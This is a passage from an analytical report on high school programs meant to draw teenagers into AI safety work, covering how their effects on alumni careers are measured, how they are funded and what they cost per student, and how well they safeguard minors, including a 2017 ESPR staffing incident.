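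Leaf also counts newsletter subscriptions as a benefit to other organizations. Applicants for its winter 2026 cohort could sign up for newsletters on the application form, which produced about 7,000 subscriptions for six partners. Leaf valued these at $32,000 to $75,000, or about $5 to $11 each. More than 60 percent came from applicants Leaf rejected, even assuming that every student it accepted signed up for all six. Selective programs can therefore spread ideas beyond their own students. But the partners included Giving What We Can and High-Impact Medicine, so many of these subscriptions are weak evidence of interest in AI, and applicants can subscribe without ever opening the emails.

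### The older camps

Students from SPARC's first camps are now around 30, old enough to be several years into a career. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund the camp in 2016, it thought SPARC was too new, and its students too young, for anyone to assess its impact easily. It relied instead on its good opinion of the instructors and on the students' exceptional talent. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists five questions that the foundation planned to ask later. Three are about the new logistics manager, one is about fundraising, and one is about what the manager had enabled SPARC to do. An answer to that last question might have mentioned alumni but didn't have to.

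Two years later, SPARC's director could give only a few examples. Davey reported that some AI-oriented alumni had founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance, and that others were leading a "hacker house" with people in Silicon Valley. Neither was an AI safety project, though both fit the director's stated aim of producing leaders in any field, as almost any successful career would. He also said that alumni with different interests were forming social groups, and that he didn't know what would become of them.

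The Atlas Fellowship's participants are younger, at about 17 to 23. The clearest career effect described so far was on one of its teachers, Aric Floyd. He met Chana Messinger while teaching at Atlas, and she later brought him to 80,000 Hours to present videos about AI because they had worked well together. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes his account. Leaf and Non-Trivial also gave paid roles to 42 young adults in their latest year of programs, and some used the experience to get work at other organizations or to improve what they did there. A program for teenagers may therefore bring people into the field by employing them, even if none of its students enter it.

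### Asking people already in the field

Researchers can ask people who already work on AI safety how they got there, instead of tracking students over time. The table shows how often high school programs came up in four surveys. Only the 2020 and 2023 surveys focused on people who work, or are likely to work, on large-scale risks.

| Survey | People who answered | High school programs they named |
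|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | People involved in effective altruism | Two wrote in SPARC, and one SHIC, as where they first heard of it |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-run future | "Several" said SPARC and ESPR had helped them |
| Harris, 2023 | 63 British teenagers from Leaf's programs | About a third first or mainly heard of effective altruism from Leaf or Non-Trivial |
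| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | 329 people working on large-scale risks or likely to | Seven named ESPR and six named Atlas among their four main influences |

The share in Harris's survey is high because everyone who answered had joined a Leaf program. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* didn't list SPARC as an option, and only two people wrote it in. Others who first heard of effective altruism at SPARC may have chosen a listed option, such as a friend.

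Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey comes closest to showing who enters AI safety. It asked respondents to list, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their career paths. University groups came first with 82 mentions, or 25 percent of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66. ESPR and Atlas together had at most 13, or 4 percent. SPARC doesn't appear in the published table, where the least common influences had five mentions each.

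These totals aren't adjusted for how many people each program had reached. ESPR takes about thirty students per camp. If it had taught 200 people by 2023 (a guess), and all seven who named it had been students rather than staff, they would be 3.5 percent of its alumni. University groups, with 82 mentions, would match that rate if they had reached about 2,300 people, but they had probably reached many more. ESPR is far more selective, though, so a higher rate wouldn't prove that it had a larger effect on each student.

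The Coefficient Giving author acknowledges other problems with the sample. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that recruit people to the field. Because a funder ran the survey, respondents may have been more likely to think of programs it had paid for. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when Leaf and Non-Trivial were just starting, so their absence from the table is not evidence against them.

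### How early people first met the ideas

According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent to the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and existential risk, at age 20, and 27 percent did so at 18 or younger. High school programs could therefore have introduced at most about 27 percent of respondents to these ideas. The actual share was probably far lower, since all but one of the respondents who first encountered the ideas in a class did so at university.

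Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that only 9 percent, or about 18 people, had first heard of the ideas at 16 or younger. These figures limit only how many people programs could have introduced to the ideas, because a program can also matter to someone who already knows them.

Many respondents wished they had started earlier. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age to hear about the ideas, often because they could then have chosen a more suitable subject at university. When asked how to interest people very similar to themselves, about 10 percent recommended starting outreach younger, particularly in high school, as abergal and ClaireZabel reported in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021). Since 126 people answered that question, about 13 made this recommendation.

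Five people wished they had heard of the ideas two to four years later. Three of them had first heard of the ideas at 18 or younger, and Open Philanthropy estimates that they made up about 6 percent of respondents who had done so. That figure is low, but people who had turned away from the ideas were very unlikely to receive the survey. Open Philanthropy also cautions that respondents' preferred ages may be unreliable, because respondents may have wanted to appear to have always been sympathetic to effective altruism, or may have remembered their younger selves' views as closer to their present ones than they were.

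### What each method misses

Organizers who trace alumni start with everyone who attended and then lose touch with some, most often those who have moved on to something else. A survey of professionals excludes such people from the start. Rose described the 2020 survey as mainly "data about success stories", with very little about people who started toward this work and turned away.

Suppose a camp has 300 alumni and 15 of them, or 5 percent, work in AI safety. The organizers trace 120 alumni. Because people in the field are easier to find, these include 12 of the 15, and the organizers report a rate of 10 percent. A researcher surveys 300 of the 1,500 people in the field and finds three who attended the camp. The researcher correctly reports that camp alumni make up 1 percent of the field, but a reader could easily mistake this for the share of alumni who work in AI safety. The camp may also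 have permanently discouraged some of the other 285 alumni from pursuing the subject, and the researcher's survey would not reach them.

Tracing therefore tends to overstate a program's success. A survey can make a small program look unimportant even if it helped its few students a lot, and can also hide any harm the program did to the rest.

The same problem affects records of older students. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people who had completed later-stage fellowships, and reports that 80 percent of alumni were working in AI safety. That figure may be too high, because someone who left to work at a bank may drop the fellowship from their profile and so be missing from the data, while someone looking for a job in AI safety has good reason to list it.

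Organizers could avoid much of the bias by looking up everyone on a complete enrollment list. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 later-stage programs by an evaluation specialist, recommends checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, because this information is often public and doesn't depend on survey responses. A high school program would have to wait much longer, perhaps eight years. The reviewer also advises programs to get applicants' consent or document another legal basis for the research, and to analyze the data without identifying anyone. Consent matters even more for high school programs, because someone who applied to a camp at 15 may not want it to keep track of them at 25.

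Like high school programs, other programs tend to have weak alumni records. None of the 17 programs had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The Talos Fellowship, a program in AI policy, said in a donation appeal that 58 of its 83 alumni, or 70 percent, had gone on to work in the field. Many of the other programs' figures didn't include these counts.

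Even a complete list of jobs wouldn't show how much the field had grown, because some alumni would have entered it anyway and, as the reviewer points out, an employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. The review quotes an estimate that research programs will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so an alum who takes a junior research post this year may have displaced a nearly identical candidate. An alum who starts an organization, or fills a post that had been empty for months, is much less likely to have displaced anyone.

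### One path from ESPR to Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, has publicly described how he came to work on AI safety and named ESPR as one of the main influences. His account also appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The table lists the steps in his path and the questions about the camp that they leave unanswered.

| Stage | What happened | What is uncertain about ESPR's role |
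|---|---|---|
| Age 14 | A piece of Harry Potter fan fiction led him to LessWrong and effective altruism | None, since this came before the camp |
| Age 17–18 | At ESPR he took in ideas about ambition, agency and clear thinking, and met people in the community | He might have picked up the same ideas online |
| University | He made friends through Cambridge's effective altruism group and began to consider a related career | He might have joined the group without the camp |
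| Second year | A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety and connected him with people in the field | He already knew some of them, perhaps through ESPR |
| 2020–21 | He came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then chose a year of AI safety internships | The camp may have made him more willing to take the risk |
| After the internships | He joined Anthropic and found that he was well suited to studying the inner workings of AI models | Little, since he thinks he was by then almost certain to stay |

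ESPR didn't introduce Nanda to AI safety or settle his choice of career. Years after the camp, he still expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". He also says he lacked the agency to contact people he already knew in the field, although he had learned about agency at ESPR.

The camp could still have mattered a great deal. A student who already has friends in the community may be more comfortable at a university group's first meeting. But Cambridge was one of the places where someone like Nanda was most likely to meet these ideas again. In the 2020 survey, Rose found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that respondents credited to all university groups.

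If Nanda had a 30 percent chance of entering the field without ESPR and a 45 percent chance with it, then, given that he did enter, there would be a one in three chance that the camp made the difference. Nobody can observe those percentages, and even he could only guess at them. An organizer can accurately list him as an alum working in AI safety, but crediting the camp with his whole career would require assuming that he would otherwise be at Jane Street.

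The essay's author chose Nanda and the others who tell their stories there, and doesn't claim that they are typical. Max Nadeau's story shows what an earlier program might add. In high school he decided that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on the problem until he got to Harvard. He thinks that meeting the AI safety community there changed his path. A camp or online course could have told him about the field a year or two sooner, but it probably wouldn't have added a person to the field, since he entered it anyway.

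### Alumni who work on AI capabilities

Some students who learn about powerful AI will decide to build it. Many people in AI safety worry that this work, called capabilities research, brings the dangers closer. A program that inspires ten safety researchers and five capabilities researchers has a less impressive record than one that inspires only the ten safety researchers. Organizers need to count both groups to know which kind of program they run.

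Leaf and Non-Trivial's published list of outcomes has no category for capabilities work, but it includes medals at the International Olympiad of AI. These medals show that a student is good at training AI models, a skill that is as useful to a company racing to release a stronger model as it is in safety research.

MATS, whose fellows are older than high school students, reported that three alumni who had completed its full program before winter 2023–24 described themselves as working or interning on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and the third was at an incubator working on "AI safety-boosting startups". MATS had originally listed five people, then removed two who hadn't completed the program in time. It also disclosed that two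 of the remaining three had responded too late to be included in its statistics.

Those three descriptions show how poorly a single label can fit. The person at the incubator seems to have been trying to make AI safer, and the one who split their time between alignment and pretraining belongs in both columns. Sorting alumni by employer would be worse, because people at the same company can do very different work. Nanda has worked on safety at two companies that build some of the most powerful AI systems, where other employees may work only on making those systems more powerful.

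Organizers could ask alumni what they work on and how they divide their time, and publish the answers under safety, capabilities, both and neither. Some answers would still be hard to classify. A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* noted that people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has been good or bad for safety. The method makes AI systems more likely to do what people ask and easier to sell. Organizers might therefore disagree about whether an alum who improves it counts as a success or a loss.

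## Grant records: who pays and what it costs

A few large donors have paid for most of the risk-focused programs. Open Philanthropy, whose grants came mainly from the foundation Good Ventures, supported SPARC, Atlas and Non-Trivial. Good Ventures stopped funding high school programs in 2024. The cost per student ranges from a few hundred dollars for a Leaf course to about $50,000 for Atlas.

### SPARC's budget

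SPARC spent about $90,000 in 2015. If it had 30 students, about as many as it plans for today, it spent about $3,000 per student on a two-week camp. It could run this cheaply because nearly all its instructors were volunteers. Its funding included some money from companies and a three-year grant from the Future of Life Institute worth about $30,000 a year, but it had no reserve fund.

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to SPARC of $304,000 over two years. The first year's $137,000, about one and a half times SPARC's 2015 budget, went toward alumni events, travel, unexpected costs and half the salary of a full-time logistics manager. Jacob Steinhardt, who raised SPARC's corporate money, told the foundation that without the grant he would have to spend more time looking for sponsors and might not find enough.

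The grant was partly meant to free the instructors for other work, which the foundation considered important in several cases. If a manager who books rooms and buses gives an AI researcher an extra month for research, the field gets a benefit that cost per student doesn't measure, even if the camp has no effect on its students.

Open Philanthropy supported SPARC again in 2018, and in August 2022 it recommended $700,000 over two years. That is $350,000 a year, nearly four times SPARC's spending in 2015. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), Open Philanthropy believed the camp could encourage students to pursue ideas and projects related to effective altruism and longtermism.

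### The Atlas scholarships

Atlas Fellowship began with far more money than SPARC. When it announced its $50,000 scholarships in April 2022, it named two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By July each had provided $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy made its grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. It added $1.8 million in December 2022 and $2 million later, bringing Open Philanthropy's total to $8.8 million.

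Atlas reported 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which draws on the organization's tax filings, lists 106 students at five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one in the UK. The other five fellows may have received scholarships without attending a program, as some apparently did in 2023.

A former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected questioned its scholarships on an effective altruism forum. The critic wrote that SPARC and ESPR already attracted talented teenagers without paying them, and that many Atlas fellows had parents who could afford college. The critic put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and asked why Atlas offered $50,000 if $25,000 would attract, say, 80 to 90 percent of the same applicants.

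That percentage was a guess. If 80 to 90 of 100 fellows would have come for $25,000, offering all of them $50,000 costs an extra $2.5 million to attract the other 10 to 20, or $125,000 to $250,000 each. Atlas could have given those places to other applicants, so the extra expense makes sense only if the students it attracted were much more promising than their replacements.

Some commenters thought they could be. One argued that if a few people have most of the impact, a single fellow at the 99th percentile of potential could be worth more than ten at the 95th. The commenter also said that it might take a larger offer to interest students from rich families. Both arguments depend on Atlas being able to recognize such students at 17, and it is doubtful that application scores can reliably distinguish between applicants at that level.

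Fellows also defended the scholarship money. One cited a poll of 50 to 60 fellows in which seven said their parents were already paying for everything, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their borrowing. Another commenter replied that students had a reason to say yes if they thought the poll might lead to more funding. Several fellows valued the scholarship because they could spend it on things other than tuition. One was considering a year abroad at a company that might not pay.

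Another fellow said the prize gave applicants a reason to study the essay on AI risk in the application. If so, some of the benefit went to people Atlas rejected.

One organizer welcomed thoughtful criticism in principle but declined to answer the post, saying it had done too much collateral damage, including by leaking documents. Other commenters objected to the critic's use of unverified rumors, though some were glad to see a large grant questioned in public.

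### The smaller scholarship

Atlas cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000 in 2023 and still chose 99 fellows, so it didn't need the larger offer to fill its places. The cut saved nearly $4 million on a group of that size. To learn whether the larger offer had attracted better students, Atlas would have had to compare the two years' applicants, including those who turned down a place.

Even with the smaller scholarship, Atlas spent about $50,600 for each of the 88 students who attended in 2023. Its total expenses that year were $4.46 million, according to the tax return reproduced in Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*.

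| Atlas's expenses in 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and other costs of premises | $1.13 million | 25% |
| Scholarships, including any grants to foreign organizations | $0.99 million | 22% |
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.73 million | 16% |
| Legal and accounting fees | $0.23 million | 5% |
| Travel | $0.18 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $1.18 million | 27% |

Premises cost more than scholarships. Atlas earned $364,000 by renting out space, which would reduce its net cost to about $46,500 per student. Even without scholarships, it would have spent about $39,000 per student before rental income.

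The 2022 accounts are harder to use. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* lists expenses of $3.53 million, or about $33,000 for each of the 106 students, which is less than the $50,000 scholarship alone. Either some of the first year's costs are missing, perhaps because the Centre for Effective Altruism paid them from the first grant, or some fellows received less than the full scholarship. Atlas also recorded scholarships at less than face value because it would pay them over several years.

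### The collapse of FTX and the end of Atlas

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund ended with it. Atlas ran for another year with further grants from Open Philanthropy. Jonas Vollmer then announced the program's closure in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), giving three reasons.

- He had hoped to teach hundreds of students a year, but funding for programs like Atlas had changed and was unlikely to support that growth.
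- Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped.
- AI was advancing rapidly, and he and other staff thought they would have more impact by working on AI safety themselves.

The loss of FTX, one of Atlas's two original funders, presumably contributed to the change Vollmer described, although he didn't mention FTX by name. At the 2023 cost per student, 300 students would have required about $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy had given Atlas $8.8 million in total.

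The third reason could have applied even if Atlas had been well funded. It extends the argument about fast AI timelines to the organizers themselves, and others could leave high school programs for the same reason if they come to expect advanced AI sooner.

Atlas still owed money after it closed. At the end of 2023 it had $2.9 million in cash and owed $3.1 million in grants. In 2024 it paid about $688,000 in scholarships it had promised earlier, according to Impala. The scholarships didn't expire, and one fellow wrote on the forum during the first year that they and many fellows they knew hadn't used the money yet.

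### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. It said that working across so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in more and had enough time for. It also said that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work and was made without Open Philanthropy's staff.

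The announcement gives only these general reasons and doesn't mention high school programs. Dustin Moskovitz, who created Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, wrote in online comments about the decision that "energy, attention, stress, political influence" were scarcer than capital. His examples included insect welfare and research on digital minds, but they don't explain why he and Tuna stopped funding programs for teenagers.

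The Open Philanthropy staff member who handled Non-Trivial's grants still wanted donors to support the program. In a statement that Non-Trivial published that December, the staff member said Open Philanthropy's estimates suggested that the program met the foundation's cost-effectiveness standard for this kind of outreach. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had found the program ineffective. But the statement did not include the estimates, which a donor would need to check this.

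SPARC received a final grant of $180,000 in August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024). This was an exit grant, which gives an organization time to find other donors. At the rate of the 2022 grant, it would have lasted about six months. SPARC has continued to run its summer camp.

Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers* lists grants to Non-Trivial of $1 million in July 2022, $316,000 in May 2023 and $1.3 million in October 2023. According to EA Forum, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had together given $1 million by July 2022, so the collapse of FTX may have affected Non-Trivial.

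In December 2024, Non-Trivial said it had enough money for most of 2025 but still needed about $360,000 for that year and $1 million for 2026. Its smallest plan for 2025 was for 50 fellows and 500 students in Research Foundations. The next larger plan was for 150 fellows and 800 students, with the same three core staff. It said it needed early commitments to keep its team because it made decisions about programs and partners in the spring.

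Longterm Wiki lists a $394,000 grant to Non-Trivial from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in effective altruism, for an additional 100 students. It is dated October 2024, two months before the appeal, so it is unclear whether it reduced the published gap. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $916,374 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025). Spread evenly, that is about $458,000 a year, less than half of what Non-Trivial had wanted for 2026.

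Leaf was also short of money after its 2024 programs. It asked for £70,000 (about $90,000), less than Atlas had spent on two students in 2023. The money was to help Leaf continue and expand over the next six to 12 months, and Leaf warned that its future was uncertain without it.

### Who pays in 2026

Non-Trivial and Leaf say they are ready to grow partly because of a multi-year commitment from Carina Initiatives and larger contributions from parents. The announcement doesn't include the size of Carina's grant. This commitment lets staff plan beyond the next cohort, but the programs would face the same problem they had in 2024 if Carina left and they hadn't found another large donor.

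Leaf's tuition offers some protection. The winter 2026 cohort brought in $45,000, so two such cohorts a year would bring in $90,000. Leaf's earlier appeal sought the same amount, which was meant to last six to 12 months. But Leaf has since taken on a larger program and more staff, so tuition probably covers a smaller share of its costs now.

Charging parents could also change what Leaf offers. Donors who care about AI safety want students to consider working on it, while parents may care more about university admission. Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* advertises university preparation and "Oxbridge/Ivy-style learning" alongside the aim of having a positive impact. A course can serve both groups, but Leaf might find it easier to sell places in its mathematics course than in a course on AI risk. Fees may also put off families who can't pay before they learn that they can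 get a free place.

Leaf and Non-Trivial said in their announcement for early 2026 that Non-Trivial relies on donations instead of tuition. A fundraising page with an appeal to parents had at one point raised $4,260 of its $50,000 goal, so gifts from families may not replace much of a foundation grant.

### Cost per student

The table shows the available figures in dollars per student. The SPARC figures are based on 30 students a year, and Leaf's £250 is converted at the exchange rate in its appeal.

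| Program | Cost per student | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, 2015 | $3,000 | Whole budget | Instructors' unpaid work |
| SPARC, 2022–24 | $11,700 | Half of the two-year grant | Other donors' money; other uses of the grant |
| Atlas, 2022 | Up to $50,000 | Scholarship only | Teaching, food, housing, travel and staff |
| Atlas, 2023 | $50,600 | All expenses, divided by students who attended | Rental income; benefits to finalists and to fellows who didn't attend |
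| Leaf, early 2024 | $320 | Leaf's estimate for each student who finished at the most intensive level | Benefits to students with less support; possibly staff work between cohorts |
| Non-Trivial, 2025 | $3,600 | $360,000 requested for 100 more fellows | Core staff and other costs already funded |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | $2,400 | Assumed budget of $300,000, divided by 125 fellows who finished | Benefits to Research Foundations students; any spending above $300,000 |

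The last figure is only an illustration. If Non-Trivial spent the $1 million it had once wanted for 2026, the cost would be $8,000 per fellow. If it spent $300,000 and the cost were divided among all 542 completions of its two programs, with students who finished both counted twice, the cost would be about $550 per completion. Research Foundations, the first stage, is shorter and needs less mentoring, so a fair division would assign more of the cost to each fellow than to each Research Foundations student.

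Part of Non-Trivial's spending goes directly to students. The $3,600 cost of each extra fellow in 2025 probably included a $2,000 scholarship, leaving about $1,600 for mentoring and other expenses. In 2026, fellows received or competed for $70,000 in scholarships, project grants and prizes, an average of $560 per fellow who finished.

Leaf's appeal provides a rough check on its estimate. If £70,000 was its whole budget for six to 12 months, it would have spent £70,000 to £140,000 a year. About 400 students finished with some support from staff in 2024, which gives £175 to £350 each. The published estimate of £250 falls within that range, although Leaf may have had other income, and some of the 400 received less support than the Fellows did.

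Atlas cost about 160 times as much per student as Leaf, but its students also spent more time in the program. If an Atlas student had ten hours of activities a day for ten days, Atlas cost about $500 per student per hour, roughly 40 times the $13 or so for Leaf's 25-hour course.

For a donor who wants more people to work on AI safety, the cost per additional person matters more than the cost per student or per hour. A program is worth its cost to such a donor if:

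Share of students it brings into the field ≥ cost per student / value of one additional person

Suppose a donor would pay $500,000 for each person a program brings into the field, not counting students who would have entered anyway. At the costs in the table, to meet that price Leaf would have to bring in one student in about 1,560, Non-Trivial one in 208 (using the $2,400 figure), SPARC one in 43 (using the later grant), and Atlas one in ten. An expensive program can still be the better choice if it changes many more careers or attracts people who accomplish far more.

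A donor will find it hard to test whether Leaf meets this condition, because Leaf could be a bargain even if its effect on careers were far too small to detect in any trial it could afford. Atlas needed a large effect, which would have been easier to detect. If 6 percent of similar students would have entered the field without the program, Atlas had to raise that share to about 16 percent. A randomized trial would need about 150 students in each group to detect that increase, and Atlas taught nearly 200 students in two years.

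## First-hand accounts and safeguarding

A former ESPR student, who first attended at 17, wrote on an effective altruism forum that the camp had been "incredibly positive" and had probably increased how much good they would do in their lifetime. But they also knew others who had "pretty negative experiences", much more with the rationality content than with effective altruism, which the camp hadn't strongly emphasized. They gave no details. One guess is that the rationality classes may have caused trouble because they were more personal, since students may have to examine their own habits and failures in a rationality exercise but reveal little about themselves in a class on cryptography.

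### Accounts from students, parents and staff

Other former participants have praised the programs too. Homerton College, Cambridge, says in its listing *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* that several current Cambridge students who attended the camp recommend it. A member of Non-Trivial's 2023 winning team said the fellowship had made them more confident and professional, and that the facilitators' feedback was especially valuable.

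Accounts like these go out of date. Chen's *Things SPARC* describes what he learned as a student at the camp in 2013 and 2014 and as a counselor in 2015. In 2018 he added a warning that the description seemed much less accurate, because his values and SPARC's direction had changed.

Several Atlas fellows defended their program in the comments on *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*, the critical post about its scholarships. One had attended the first summer session and worked as a junior counselor at the last two. This fellow said the scholarship money was available before the program began, so students could have ignored the classes, but most seemed to care about them. Another said the money would free fellows from taking corporate jobs to pay off college debt. A finalist, however, thought the application favored students from elite schools, who had learned to write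 in the style it rewarded.

The fellows had some reason to describe Atlas favorably, because many still had scholarship money to claim and one commenter understood from Atlas's website that staff approved expenses case by case.

Parents appear in these accounts mainly as donors. Parents of Leaf's early 2024 students gave £5,600, which suggests that some approved of the courses. The donations don't show how much parents knew about what their children discussed.

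Staff have been more willing to describe problems. A counselor at ESPR in 2017 wrote that volunteers had left, staff had fallen into conflict, and colleagues had only just solved problems that could have ended the camp. Unclear responsibilities discouraged people from taking on tasks. Yet when the organizers asked participants how glad they were to have come, 72 percent answered 9 or 10 out of 10. Students can enjoy a camp that its staff are struggling to run, but those staff have less attention to spare for a student in difficulty or an adult behaving oddly.

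### The ESPR incident of 2017

CFAR, which helped run ESPR at the time, later published an account of how it had wrongly let one man assist at that camp. Many of its staff had found him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. They had kept him out of several other events, but only case by case, without a formal policy. Nobody had searched online for his past writing, though a search might have revealed that several earlier communities had expelled him.

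The man persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director whether he could invite an underage student to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He did invite the student. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but the student had already decided not to go. CFAR's account doesn't mention anyone asking the student's parents.

CFAR didn't invite him to any more youth programs, but it let him keep attending events for adults. In January 2018, one of his former partners made allegations of abuse to a panel that controlled access to CFAR's events. The panel consisted of one CFAR employee and two outside volunteers. In April the panel recommended against banning him and, because of privacy concerns, left the allegations out of its report. CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation. After several people published allegations that September,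 CFAR concluded that the allegations were credible, told ESPR's students and their parents, and disbanded the panel. The employee who had passed on the man's request left in November.

The abuse allegations concerned his partners, not students at the camp. CFAR believes that no student came to harm, and the student he invited agrees. CFAR's account is unusually self-critical, which makes it more credible, but CFAR was still reporting on its own conduct. The panel had looked into his general conduct, not how the camp was run.

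People later disagreed about how close the incident came to disaster. One person argued that a school would rightly cut ties with a camp that made such mistakes, and that the student's refusal was good luck for which CFAR deserved no credit. A commenter from CFAR, who hadn't been at the camp but had heard a lot about it, was "basically certain" that staff would have stopped the trip anyway. Even if so, they would have been correcting a mistake CFAR made months earlier, when it chose him.

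The same commenter said that CFAR has since stopped running programs for minors. A separate organization in Prague has run ESPR since 2019, so the incident is poor evidence of how the camp chooses its staff now, though it gives parents a good reason to ask.

### The evidence for each kind of harm

The table lists the harms that critics of youth programs worry about, sorted by the evidence in the accounts above and in a few related comments.

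| Kind of harm | Evidence from youth programs | How much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about catastrophe | Leaf saw signs that some students felt overwhelmed in 2022, but didn't say by what | One organizer's note, which may concern something else |
| Guilt or pressure to do more | None of these accounts describes a case | No account |
| Loss of other interests | A university organizer who had taught high school students raised the possibility | A concern, with no case |
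| Reliance on one social circle | A 2017 ESPR student thought the camp might bring more contact with people in the movement | One account, which isn't a complaint |
| Misconduct by adults | The invitation at ESPR in 2017 | One incident, in the organizer's own account |
| Other bad experiences | The former ESPR student knew people who disliked the rationality content | Several people, but all from one second-hand report |

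The word "overwhelmed" can describe different problems. For Kedia, the high school student who welcomed Non-Trivial's first course, the problem with other fellowships was the difficulty of the material, which an organizer can fix by explaining it more clearly. A student who understands the argument about extinction and can't sleep because of it needs a different kind of help. Leaf's director called the evidence from 2022 anecdotal but thought it supported, to some extent, earlier concerns about outreach to this age group.

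The university organizer who worried about lost interests thought a program could greatly reduce the risk by teaching students how to keep up their altruism without exhausting themselves, and by discussing the value of activities unrelated to effective altruism. ESPR's students have taught one another swing dancing, which probably helps for the same reason.

The empty rows are weak evidence that these harms are rare. A teenager who felt guilty after a camp is unlikely to write about it on a forum read by the people who ran it. Reports from adults can't show how common these harms are among teenagers either. Adults in these communities may have an employer, housemates and friends who all belong to the same movement, while a 16-year-old usually goes home to family and school after ten days. But the student may be more easily influenced during those ten days, so the risk to teenagers could be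 smaller or larger than to adults.

### What a clean safety record can miss

Non-Trivial claimed an "excellent safety record" for its 2026 Research Foundations program, saying that no one had used its feedback forms or anonymous form to report harm from the program's content, its ideology or the way people treated one another. This is better evidence than a high satisfaction score because it concerns harm directly. Non-Trivial didn't repeat the claim for the fellowship, in which students work more closely with mentors.

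Some students who were especially likely to have had a bad experience, such as those who dropped out, may not have filled in a form. Those who finished could hope for a place in the fellowship, so they had a reason not to complain under their own names. An anonymous form removes that reason only if students believe it is anonymous. In a small discussion group, a student may expect staff to recognize an incident and guess who reported it.

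If *k* students are harmed and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that nobody reports anything is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The reporting rates in the table are assumptions.

| Chance that each student reports harm | No reports if 3 suffer harm | No reports if 10 suffer harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

With 50 cases, the chance of no reports would be only about 0.5 percent, even at the lowest reporting rate. Non-Trivial's result therefore makes widespread harm unlikely, unless hardly any student would report it. The result is much weaker evidence about whether two or three students had a bad time.

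Students may also leave an incident off a form because they don't consider it harmful. The student at ESPR didn't feel harmed by the invitation to Burning Man, although CFAR called it a clear violation of common-sense ethics. An organizer would learn more by asking students about events, such as whether any adult messaged them privately, or whether anyone invited them somewhere outside the program or asked them to keep something secret. Students can answer these questions without deciding whether anybody did something wrong.

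### Laws and official guidance

The *Young Person Safeguarding Policy* (2024) of the Sutton Trust, an education charity, gives an idea of the rules that apply to programs for teenagers in Britain. It draws on laws including the Children Act 1989 and the Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006, which covers barring unsuitable people from working with children. It also draws on government guidance for schools and a code of practice for out-of-school settings.

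Organizations that are not schools have more freedom. Trinity Hall's *Safeguarding Policy* (2024) explains that this Cambridge college is subject to the 2006 Act but not to the schools guidance, though it takes the guidance into account. A residential camp in Somerset is probably in a similar position. If so, the schools guidance would be a useful standard even where the camp has no duty to follow it.

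Camp rules in the United States vary by state, and families often also rely on professional standards. *Top Safety Questions to Ask About Summer Camp*, a guide for parents from the hospital group Atlantic Health, cites the American Camp Association's position that any reputable camp must include a criminal background check in its staff screening.

Some AI safety organizations also admit teenagers to programs for adults. Apart Research (2025) has a policy for anyone under 18 who joins its fellowships, conferences or short research events. It commits to following the law in every relevant jurisdiction, including labor law for young interns. It also plans to determine when staff must report suspected abuse to the authorities, and to buy insurance that covers abuse after taking legal advice. An online program with students in 30 countries would face the same legal questions on a larger scale.

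### Safeguarding from recruitment to support

Safeguarding begins with vetting and training leaders before students arrive. The *Safeguarding Policy* of EXVAC, a student-run group at Oxford that takes children on holiday, requires every leader to pass an enhanced check by the Disclosure and Barring Service, the government body that handles criminal records checks in England. Leaders must also provide two references and proof of identity, and be trained to recognize abuse. If a volunteer has lived abroad, EXVAC seeks a check from that country, and supervises them closely if it can't get one.

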